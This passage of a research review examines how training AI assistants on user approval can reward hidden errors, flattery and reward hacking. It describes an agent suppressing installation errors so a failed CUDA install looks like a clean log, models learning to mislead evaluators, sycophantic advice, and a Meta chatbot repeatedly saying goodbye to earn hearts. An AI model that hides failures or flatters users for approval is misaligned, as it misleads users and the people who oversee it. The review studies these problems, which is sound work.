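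But code can run and still be wrong. A program that adds up the wrong column of a spreadsheet will produce a total without an error message. Kabir and colleagues found that 98% of ChatGPT's code examples had correct syntax, but many contained faulty logic or used other software incorrectly. All 12 programmers in their study ran part of at least one answer, and the group still missed 39% of the wrong answers. They had the most trouble when checking an answer meant setting up a full programming environment or reading long documentation. User complaints are therefore good evidence about code that crashes, but much weaker evidence about code that runs and gives the wrong result.

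### Training on a partial view

Missed errors become more serious when a company trains on feedback, because training can favour behaviour that hides them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze this mathematically. In their model, an AI system carries out a sequence of events s with a true value to the user of G(s). The user sees only some of it, such as a log or a final answer, which the theory calls the observation o. From this the user forms a belief about what might have happened, and judges the work by the average value of those possibilities:

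G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

B(s′ | o) is the probability the user assigns to the sequence s′ after seeing o, and the sum runs over every sequence the user thinks possible. Ordinary RLHF treats the user as if they had seen everything, so it learns G_obs instead of G and trains the system to do work that looks good to the user.

Lang and colleagues define two harmful results. In deceptive inflation, the system's work looks better than before, and the user overestimates it by more. In overjustification, the work loses some real value, and the user underestimates it by less. Suppose that what happened fully determines what the user sees. They prove that if no behaviour both looks best and is truly best, the behaviour RLHF selects must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

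In one example, an agent that installs software has already installed a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. The attempt may fail, and the agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the installation fails with errors suppressed, the user sees the same log as if the agent had installed the driver and stopped.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 11, stopping after the driver is worth 1, a visible failure is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user also doesn't know about it. Suppose also that half of all attempts succeed, and that a user who sees a log that doesn't mention CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. That user would value the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

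| Agent's plan | True average value | Average value as the user sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Try to install CUDA and show errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try to install CUDA and hide errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |

Showing errors is best for the user, but hiding them gets better ratings, so training favours hiding them even though the user is quite suspicious. With these values, training would favour showing errors only if the user were more than five-sixths (83%) sure that silence meant a hidden failure. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive, since training reinforces whichever plan is rated higher.

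Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. In a second example, the agent installs a package, and a successful installation normally produces no message. If the user suspects that silence means the agent skipped the job, training can favour a long log that proves the work was done, even though the user would rather not read it. An assistant that lists every search and check in its answer might be responding to a similar incentive.

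More feedback can't always solve this. Lang and colleagues show that even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the user's beliefs, the feedback can fit several different sets of values. For example, a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the user's choices can't show whether they value the two cases differently. In four small simulations they ran, ordinary RLHF never learned the best behaviour. A version that accounted for the user's beliefs learned it in three, although they attributed one of those successes to luck.

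The theory assumes a single user with stable values who compares pairs of outcomes consistently, so it doesn't predict how often assistants learn to hide failures. But its central assumption fits many current products. For example, ChatGPT can search the web and summarize what it finds, and users can give the summary a thumbs-up without ever opening the pages.

### An experiment with human evaluators

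Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes errors harder for people to catch in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on two tasks and compared people's judgements of outputs from before and after training. In the reading task, evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, with the model arguing for one of them. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it.

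After training, evaluators' approval rate rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the reading task and by 14.3 points in programming, but correctness barely improved. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% and from 47% to 70% on the reading task, and from 30% to 48% in programming. Evaluators were trying as hard as before. They used the full three minutes for reading both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training.

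The programs show how this could happen. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Before training, wrong programs typically failed an evaluator's first test, but after training, some passed every test the evaluator wrote. The wrong programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

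Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original study's code. In the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument for being persuasive but not for being correct. When they fixed both problems in one version of the task and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming task, where the code also cut short about 35% of the prompts.

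Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the reward model deliberately, because real evaluators often lack the time to check a long source. That defence is partly reasonable for deployment feedback, since a reward model without the source is in much the same position as a user who gives a thumbs-up without opening it. But it doesn't justify withholding most of the passage from the model being trained, which meant that accuracy could do little to raise that model's reward. The corrected run suggests that a model with access to the facts may more easily earn approval by being right.

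The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF with paid annotators teaches models to mislead. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that there is an incentive to mislead, and they point out that optimizing for user feedback has already caused deployed systems to do so.

### Do the remaining errors get harder to see?

As models improve, obvious errors become rarer, so subtle errors may make up a larger share of those that remain. Suppose an old model makes 2,000 obvious errors and 1,000 subtle ones in 10,000 responses, and its successor makes 200 obvious errors and 500 subtle ones. The new model makes 77% fewer errors, but the subtle share rises from 33% to 71%. If users complain about 5% of obvious errors and 0.2% of subtle ones, complaints fall by 89%, from 102 to 11. A company that relied on complaints would overestimate the improvement and have fewer leads for finding the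 remaining errors.

Nobody seems to have measured this share across successive generations of assistants, so the evidence is indirect. ChatGPT's code in 2023 already had few syntax errors but plenty of faulty logic, which fits the prediction that easily spotted errors disappear first. Anthropic found that users question finished-looking work less, which would also support the prediction if better models produce more such work. Wen and colleagues observed errors becoming harder to spot during training, but the problems with their code make that result hard to generalize.

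Better models could also help users find errors. Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted a second AI system were more accurate, but more careful people may be more likely to consult one. In the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash repaired most of the planted errors without help from a user. It may do worse on its own errors, because the false belief that produced a mistake could also lead it to approve the answer.

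## Do users give higher ratings to responses that flatter or harm them?

On average, people rate a response somewhat higher when it takes their side, even if they were in the wrong, but many people don't share this preference. Users may prefer such a response because they don't notice that it is wrong, or because they enjoy being told they are right.

### Agreement in preference data

The early evidence came from paid annotators. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset, in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful response in each pair. GPT-4 compared the two responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature counted:

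P(people prefer A to B) = σ(α1·φ1 + α2·φ2 + ... + α23·φ23)

Each φ is 1 if response A shows more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature, and σ is the same function as in the reward model. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices left out of its training data, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same dataset. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although truthfulness also helped. No single feature shifted the probability that A was chosen by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%.

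The same researchers also tested responses to 266 misconceptions. For each one, a user stated the false belief and received either a persuasive response that agreed or a response that corrected it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

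This second test shows that a false answer can persuade people, but not that people like being agreed with. The misconception wasn't the crowdworkers' own, so the response wasn't flattering them. They also couldn't look anything up, and the researchers had picked the most convincing of 4,096 attempts at agreement.

The first test has a different weakness. It didn't account for whether the user was right, and a response that agrees with a correct claim deserves to win. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) used a language model to label users' claims in three datasets as valid, invalid or something in between, and to score how far each response agreed. In HH-RLHF, which includes the data from the 2023 study, crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests. In Chatbot Arena, users vote on answers to their own requests. Community Alignment collected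 choices from annotators in five countries. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
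| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support a broad claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter, since the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate.

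That conclusion is reasonable for paid annotators, but less so for users. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to deployment feedback, and its users' preference for agreement was much stronger when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Their preference also rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high, while among the HH-RLHF crowdworkers it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. This fits the worry behind Schulman's question about whether people should judge responses to their own prompts. The comparison is rough, however, because some categories may contain little more than 100 response pairs, and the two responses in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, which can differ in many other ways.

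### Experiments with flattering advice

In an experiment, researchers can control how much a response flatters and ask every participant for a rating, so the results don't depend on which users would have chosen to leave feedback. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. A first version came out in 2025, and the full study appeared in *Science*.

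They began by measuring how often 11 AI models endorse what users have done. On general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than people did. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

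In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes like these and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticised their actions. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

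Despite this, participants rated the flattering responses 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also reported 6% to 9% more trust in the flattering chatbot and were 13% more willing to return to it. In the live chat, the quality ratings differed by about half a point out of seven. A reward model trained on many ratings could still learn this modest difference.

In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the supposed AI replies lower, but flattery changed their view of the dispute just as much whichever source they were told. They often described flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they may have approved of the replies partly because they thought them impartial.

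These experiments compared flattery only with criticism, so they don't show whether people liked the praise or disliked the criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral chatbot, created by having a second model remove affirming language from ordinary responses. In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the flattering or the neutral chatbot. Those who used the flattering one rated it higher for emotional support and for making them feel valued, but the two groups' ratings of practical advice did not differ significantly.

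In another experiment, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which. 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that its advice was objective.

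Feeling understood can be a real benefit, and someone discussing a bereavement can judge better than any annotator whether a response provided it. But a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the response gave comfort or good advice. If a company treats it as a measure of overall quality, comforting responses will score higher even when their advice is no better.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. They assigned each person to one of the three chatbots or to none, and those with a chatbot had up to 12 conversations with it about personal decisions. Users of the flattering chatbot rated it more helpful, felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to take its advice. They also felt increasingly understood by it. By the end, however, they reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against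 5.70 out of 7).

That last difference is small, and the team had registered the measure as exploratory. Participants also didn't spend less time with other people. The team deliberately focused the conversations on choices that might be unwise, where flattery is most likely to do harm. Still, if the effect is real, ratings taken after each conversation would not reveal it, since users rated the flattering chatbot more highly throughout.

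### Do users notice flattery, and do they mind?

People can identify flattery when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants gave highly sycophantic chatbots average sycophancy ratings more than two standard deviations above those of less sycophantic ones. But the questionnaire drew their attention to flattery, and the researchers had designed the chatbots to differ. The participants who called flattering advice "objective" in Cheng's experiments had no such prompt. Users who can recognize flattery may therefore still miss it in an ordinary chat.

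Some users dislike flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes posts from ChatGPT users who found its feedback meaningless because it would validate any position. Others lost motivation when they realised that their confidence in their work rested on flattery. But some welcomed the validation, and one user defended it as helpful to a person going through a divorce. People who post about flattery probably have stronger views than most, so the posts can't show how common either reaction is.

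The complaints suggest that users mind flattery most when they need an accurate assessment, for example of a piece of writing. In Ibrahim's experiment, 45% of people chose the neutral or challenging chatbot, so a company that trains one assistant on average approval may give many users a style they don't want.

### Disempowerment on Claude.ai

Experiments collect ratings that many participants would never have given unprompted. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues looked instead at conversations that Claude users had chosen to rate. They wanted to know how users rated conversations that could leave them with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that didn't reflect their own values. They call this risk disempowerment potential and divide it into three kinds:

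- Reality distortion potential is the risk that the user will form false beliefs. For example, Claude might confirm a user's unfounded suspicion that relatives are spying on them.
- Value judgement distortion potential arises when the user hands moral judgements to Claude, for instance by asking whether a partner is "toxic" and accepting the verdict.
- Action distortion potential arises when the user hands over decisions that depend on personal values, such as by letting Claude script every message to a romantic interest.

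A transcript rarely shows what a user really values, so these categories measure only the risk of harm. The team used a separate label, actualized disempowerment, for conversations with signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind. For example, failing to correct a minor factual error counts as mild reality distortion potential, while confirming a delusion counts as severe. In a test on 50 conversations, the classifier matched a human labeller's rating 74% of the time and was within one level of it 96% of the time. The initial filter wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

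The team applied this procedure to two sets of conversations. The first, a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, shows how common the problem is. Anthropic's summary of the study reports severe reality distortion potential in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, severe value judgement distortion potential in 1 in 2,100 and severe action distortion potential in 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

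The second set contained 563,612 conversations that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher approval rate than that.

Among conversations with signs of actual harm, approval fell well below the baseline when users appeared to have adopted value judgements that weren't their own or taken actions they didn't endorse. But it stayed above the baseline when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

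The conversations suggest that a badly received message gives the sender a reason to reconsider, while someone who believes in a conspiracy can interpret any damage that follows as further proof. Users who had sent messages drafted by Claude said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", often after the recipient had rejected or blocked them. Those who had adopted false beliefs said things like "you've opened my eyes". Some of them ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, but most kept believing and expressed no regret. Users can therefore miss a false belief just as they miss subtle errors.

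Claude most often risked distorting a user's view of reality by validating what the user already believed, while outright fabrication was rare. Users usually sought these responses, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?". Anthropic argues that reducing sycophancy is necessary but won't be enough, since users also willingly let Claude make judgements for them.

### How strong is the evidence from Claude's ratings?

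The results are correlations, and Sharma and colleagues don't know how the same users would have rated a different response. The most obvious alternative explanation is that people rate personal conversations higher than technical ones. The team found the same pattern across topics, which counts against this explanation.

Selection is harder to rule out. Many of the worst conversations ran to dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and people who dislike constant validation may well have left earlier, in which case high approval partly reflects who stayed to rate. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs appeared in about 1% of rated conversations in August 2025, but in only 0.048% of the random sample that December. The dates differ, but the gap suggests that users are also much more likely to rate such conversations than typical ones.

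Timing could also have created part of the association. Approval of Claude rose from 73.4% in November 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and the share of conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the same period. The flagged conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when overall approval was higher. Suppose the flagged share was twice as high from May to October 2025 as in the seven months before. Even if flagged and unflagged conversations had the same approval rate within each month, the flagged ones would average about one percentage point above the overall baseline. Timing can therefore explain only a small gap.

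The drop in approval after harm comes partly from how the classifiers identify it. They often identify a distorted action by the user's regret, and a user who writes "you made me do stupid things" is less likely to press thumbs-up. They identify a distorted belief by signs that the user has accepted it, often gratitude, which makes a thumbs-up more likely.

The labels for actual harm are also the least tested part of the study. The researchers refined the classifiers for false beliefs and regretted actions using a few real examples. They found no examples to check the classifier for distorted value judgements, which detected no cases in the random sample. The low approval for that group is therefore weak evidence.

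The study also did not track whether individual users came to regret responses they had first approved of. It compared different conversations, some of which contained signs of harm by the time the user rated them. Regret could appear in the data only if a user returned to the same chat, mentioned what had happened and then rated a response. Many users probably never did, as with errors discovered late, so the ratings are likely to understate regret. Measuring by how much would require asking the same users again after the consequences.

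Together, the experiments and the Claude data still make it likely that users reward some responses that are bad for them. The experiments show that flattery can raise ratings when every participant gives a rating, and the Claude data show a similar pattern in ratings that people chose to give. Neither shows how many of a typical assistant's thumbs-up come from flattery.

### Why did risky conversations become more common?

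The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues caution that who gives feedback may have changed, and so may what users rate. As Claude improved, users may have had fewer basic failures to complain about, so risky conversations would make up a larger share of those rated.

The approval figures allow a rough estimate of how much this could explain. If approval rose from 73.4% to 83.7% only because complaints became rarer, while users gave as many thumbs-up as before, every 1,000 ratings would shrink to about 877. If 20 of the original 1,000 came from risky conversations and all 20 remained, their share would rise from 2.0% to 2.3%. Fewer complaints could therefore produce a modest increase without any change in how Claude or its users behaved, but they could not double the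 share.

Other changes probably contributed. Users rated more conversations about high-risk subjects such as mental health and relationships, but the share of conversations with disempowerment potential also rose within those subjects. Signs that users were vulnerable became more common too, perhaps because people had become more comfortable confiding in Claude. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it happened over several months, so the new models probably don't explain all of it.

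### Does the preference carry over to a reward model?

A reward model might learn to favour risky responses if users approve of them. The team tested this with a reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering responses, generated 32 responses to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to pick the best of each set. Its picks were about as likely to be disempowering as responses chosen at random. The reward model therefore didn't discourage disempowering responses, but it also didn't show the strong preference for them that the thumbs data might suggest.

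One example shows how hard it is to tell which preferences are mistakes. A user with a report due at five had not eaten by early afternoon and asked the assistant to "just decide for me". One response told the user to stop, eat and then work for 45 minutes. The other gave similar advice but left the decision to the user. The automated grader classified the first response as disempowering, but the reward model scored it much higher than the second (0.84 against −0.14). Many people would also prefer the first, since the user had asked for a decision and the stakes were low. A thumbs-up for it would be useful evidence about what that user needed. A preference for responses that make the decision becomes dangerous when the user asks whether to leave a marriage or stop taking a medicine.

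## What happened when companies trained chatbots on user approval?

Meta and OpenAI have both published accounts of using live users' approval to train chatbots. One team at Meta trained Meta AI to earn more heart reactions. Another Meta team, which builds chatbots that play characters, studied thumbs and similar reactions and decided not to use them directly as rewards. OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs when it trained an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days of releasing it.

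### Why Meta chose the heart

Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was frequent enough to train on, easy to read as positive or negative, and a sign of lasting satisfaction. To check for lasting satisfaction, they looked at retention, defined as whether a new user of Meta AI was still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They compared retention with the user's first-day reactions, adjusting for things such as how many prompts the user sent and how often they asked for images.

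| Reaction on the first day | Change in the odds of staying per 10 extra percentage points |
|---|---|
| Heart | × 1.08 |
| Thumbs-up | × 1.05 |
| Thumbs-down | × 0.93 |

The odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving. For someone who received ten responses, ten percentage points means one extra reaction. If 30% of new users normally stayed, 31.6% of similar users who gave one more heart would stay, and 28.5% of those who gave one more thumbs-down would.

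Meta's team trained on hearts alone because they had a stronger link with retention than the thumbs-up. But the thumbs-down predicted who would leave almost as well as the heart predicted who would stay. The heart was associated with 1.08 times the odds of retention, and the thumbs-down with 0.93 times the odds, which is the same as dividing them by 1.075.

These figures compare different people. People who enjoy sending hearts may also enjoy chatbots, and would have come back anyway, so the link doesn't show that a model that gets more hearts will keep more users. Han and colleagues later ran an A/B test that could have checked this, but they report only its effect on hearts.

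### What the reward model learned from hearts

The team trained a reward model on a million responses, 100,000 of which had received a heart. The real share was 0.1%, but the team used a higher one because a model that is trained on almost no positive examples has little to learn from. Every response without a heart counted as negative. The model took up to ten turns of the conversation as input and estimated the chance that the latest response would get a heart.

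Given one response with a heart and one without, both from conversations held after its training data ended, the model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. However, the two responses usually came from different conversations. Hearts are more common in chats where people bond with the AI, ask for recommendations or work on personal writing, so the model could do well partly by recognizing those kinds of chat, without distinguishing the better of two replies to the same person.

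When the team read responses that had received hearts, they found many with an encouraging tone, many that ended the conversation pleasantly, and some factual answers that users had taken to be correct. The reward model learned to recognize warmth and farewells, but it was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, presumably because users also send hearts to wrong answers that they believe. The team concluded that the reward model was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

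It also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals. People rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused them, even if they accept the reason. Because silence counted as negative, a refusal the user quietly accepted looked the same as one that made the user angry. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such cases with a safety classifier, but this made little difference, so they kept the cases in and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the effect.

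### Training for hearts

The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). At each step the model wrote four responses to a prompt, a reward model picked the best, and training moved the model towards that response. After about 10,000 steps, the team randomly assigned live users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

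| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase means a rise from about 1,000 to about 1,280 hearts per million responses. The smaller gain is uncertain. Han and colleagues give it a 95% confidence interval of under 1% to about 19%, compared with 19% to 37% for the larger gain. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though a single enthusiastic user can send many hearts.

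The responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they didn't get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Some of this gain may well be a real improvement, because people who come to a chatbot for company may want a warmer one, and the annotators' idea of helpfulness hadn't produced that warmth.

Han and colleagues report a 4% loss of helpfulness at the lower weight and a 16% loss at the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Differences between scores are easier to interpret because a formula converts them into predicted preferences. If the published scores follow that formula, the gap of 0.25 at the higher weight means that annotators would prefer the original version's response about 56% of the time, and the gap of 0.07 at the lower weight means about 52%.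 The loss at the higher weight was therefore moderate. These estimates rest entirely on the helpfulness reward model, since the team didn't ask people to compare the versions.

As the weight rose, helpfulness fell more per additional heart. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 added about 97 hearts per million responses and lowered the helpfulness score by 0.07. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 added about 183 more and lowered the score by a further 0.18, a drop about a third larger per heart. This is only a rough estimate because the first step is so uncertain.

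### Why the model kept saying goodbye

The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason, most often when a message was unclear or contained no instruction. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and it said goodbye again each time the user typed more.

Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Users tend to send a heart because a pleasant conversation is ending, which is also when they say goodbye, rather than in response to the farewell itself. The reward model learned only that farewells and hearts occur together, so training produced farewells in conversations that weren't over.

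Both versions trained on hearts also ended their responses with about half as many questions as the original did. Some users won't miss being asked whether they need anything else, but other questions mattered. When a user said that their day was going badly, the original ended with a question about what was on their mind, while the version with a weight of 0.1 ended with reassurance and a list of resources.

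Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the higher weight, because only that version said goodbye repeatedly. But the lower-weight version also showed some reward hacking. It used "bye" almost three times as often as the original, and in one published example it answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat.

The farewells probably account for little of the gain in hearts. If the extra messages containing "bye" received hearts at twice the average rate, they would have raised the total by about 2%, compared with the actual increase of 28%. Closing phrases without that word, such as "have a wonderful day", may have added more, and the rest presumably came from the change in tone. Banning the word would remove the most obvious change in the model's behavior but leave most of what the model had learned from the hearts.

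### The heart model as a forecast

The same reward model's predictions had a 0.95 correlation with real changes in heart reactions, which suggests it was much better as a forecasting tool. Han and colleagues found that similar forecasts worked for several other reactions, but retention was much harder to predict.

Meta hadn't trained any of the ten versions behind that figure to earn hearts, so reward hacking could have broken the link in the new ones, but the forecast held up reasonably well. The reward model's average score rose by 18% and 33% in the two trained versions, while real hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. Both gaps are within the uncertainty of the live results.

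However, the version that kept saying goodbye scored highest of the three and would have come first in any comparison based on hearts. Predicting hearts accurately can't solve this problem, because users did send that version more hearts.

### Four problems with thumbs

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), by Meta's other team, describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. This team had even more reason to want users' approval, because its stated aim was to increase engagement. It measured engagement by how regularly people used the characters and how much they used them when they did.

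Their main reward nevertheless came from trained annotators, who compared two replies and chose the more engaging. The team also trained models on live behaviour to predict whether a user would continue the chat within ten minutes, leave a heart or a thumb, or write a comment. The predictions of thumbs-up and continued chats looked promising at first, because they correlated well with the annotators' reward model and ranked versions similarly. But the team decided that these predictions were too easy to exploit as a direct reward, for four reasons, which they based on observations but didn't support with figures.

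One problem is delayed feedback. Suppose a user asks for a story, the chatbot asks what kind, and the user gives the finished story a thumbs-up. The question may have improved the story, but it gets no credit. If silence counts as negative feedback, the question is penalized. Nie and colleagues found that models trained on thumbs ratings favored long answers over clarifying questions.

Another is ending bias. Users often give a thumbs-up as a chat closes, when the character is thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model can learn to associate approval with thanks and goodbyes. Nie and colleagues say this reproduces the sycophancy seen in ChatGPT, but that is their interpretation, since OpenAI's accounts don't mention the ends of conversations. The goodbyes in Meta AI are a closer match, and they are useful evidence because they come from a different product and a different button.

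The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose the two uses receive equal numbers of ratings, and 90% are positive for romantic chats but only 50% for images. A model could predict a thumbs-up for every romantic chat, guess on the images, and be right 70% of the time without assessing the quality of any response.

Finally, the models relied too heavily on the user's mood in earlier turns. A user who is already delighted is likely to give the next reply a thumbs-up even if it is mediocre. Nie and colleagues call this confounding context.

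The team trained on conversations with a fixed history, so all the candidate replies to a prompt shared the same topic and earlier turns. A reward model that relied only on those would give every candidate a similar score, and the chatbot would learn very little. This would do harm only if a reply could make the conversation resemble a more popular kind, for instance by becoming flirtatious. Delayed feedback and ending bias are more directly harmful, because the chatbot can always skip a question or add a compliment.

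A better reward model would not stop every bad habit. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, so using emojis could not raise the chatbot's score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They conclude that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations it trained on. A company that trains on its own chatbot's conversations may therefore strengthen habits that no user rewarded.

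### The failure of version 12

Seven of the eight versions that the team released after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement. The exception was version 12: in a seven-day A/B test, people used the characters about as regularly as before (+0.05%), but active users used them 2.9% less. Version 11 had increased use among active users by 18.2%.

The reward model had predicted a large improvement. On conversations from users, it scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for the successful versions. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. They now aim for about 60% and treat anything above 65%, or a large gap between the user and tester figures, as a warning.

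That limit is a sensible precaution, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one failure. Version 12 also used far more emojis than most versions, which the team thinks made it sound formulaic. But emoji use had already jumped in version 11, which was one of the most successful releases.

It isn't clear how much user approval contributed to the failure. Nie and colleagues cite version 12 as a reason not to train directly on thumbs, but they attribute the failure to the reward model in general and don't say that thumbs were part of its reward. The case shows how a chatbot can exploit a reward model built from data on how people chat, but it is weaker evidence about thumbs in particular.

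### Ranking instead of rewarding

After this, the team used its predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the chat only to help rank candidate replies. For each prompt from a real user, a model wrote several replies and the reward model scored them. If the best one passed a minimum score, the team added it to the examples the next version learned to imitate.

The thumbs ratings have a limited effect on the chatbot because they only help choose among a handful of replies that an existing model has already written, and the choice also depends on annotators' preferences. Han and colleagues also picked the best of several replies, but they did so thousands of times while the model was changing. If each round makes the model slightly more cheerful, the next round starts with more cheerful candidates.

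A model that predicts thumbs ratings will still tend to choose a warm farewell over a question. Nie and colleagues say that their approach keeps the reward model's preference for new versions below 70%, but they don't report what happens when they leave the thumbs ratings out, so it is hard to know whether the ratings improve the ranking.

Users' recent messages to the characters were also valuable as training prompts, even though annotators supplied most of the judgement about what made a good reply. The team trained two versions from the same starting point, one on recent prompts from users of the latest model and the other on prompts from users of earlier models. In an A/B test, the recent prompts led to 10.6% more use among active users and 1.6% more regular use.

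### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's case involved far more people, since about 500 million used ChatGPT each week. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the events for *The New York Times* from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had built many candidate versions of GPT-4o, picked the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on some of its users. A version known internally as HH was the clear winner. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to return the next day.

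OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about the flattery. When one mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. According to OpenAI, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

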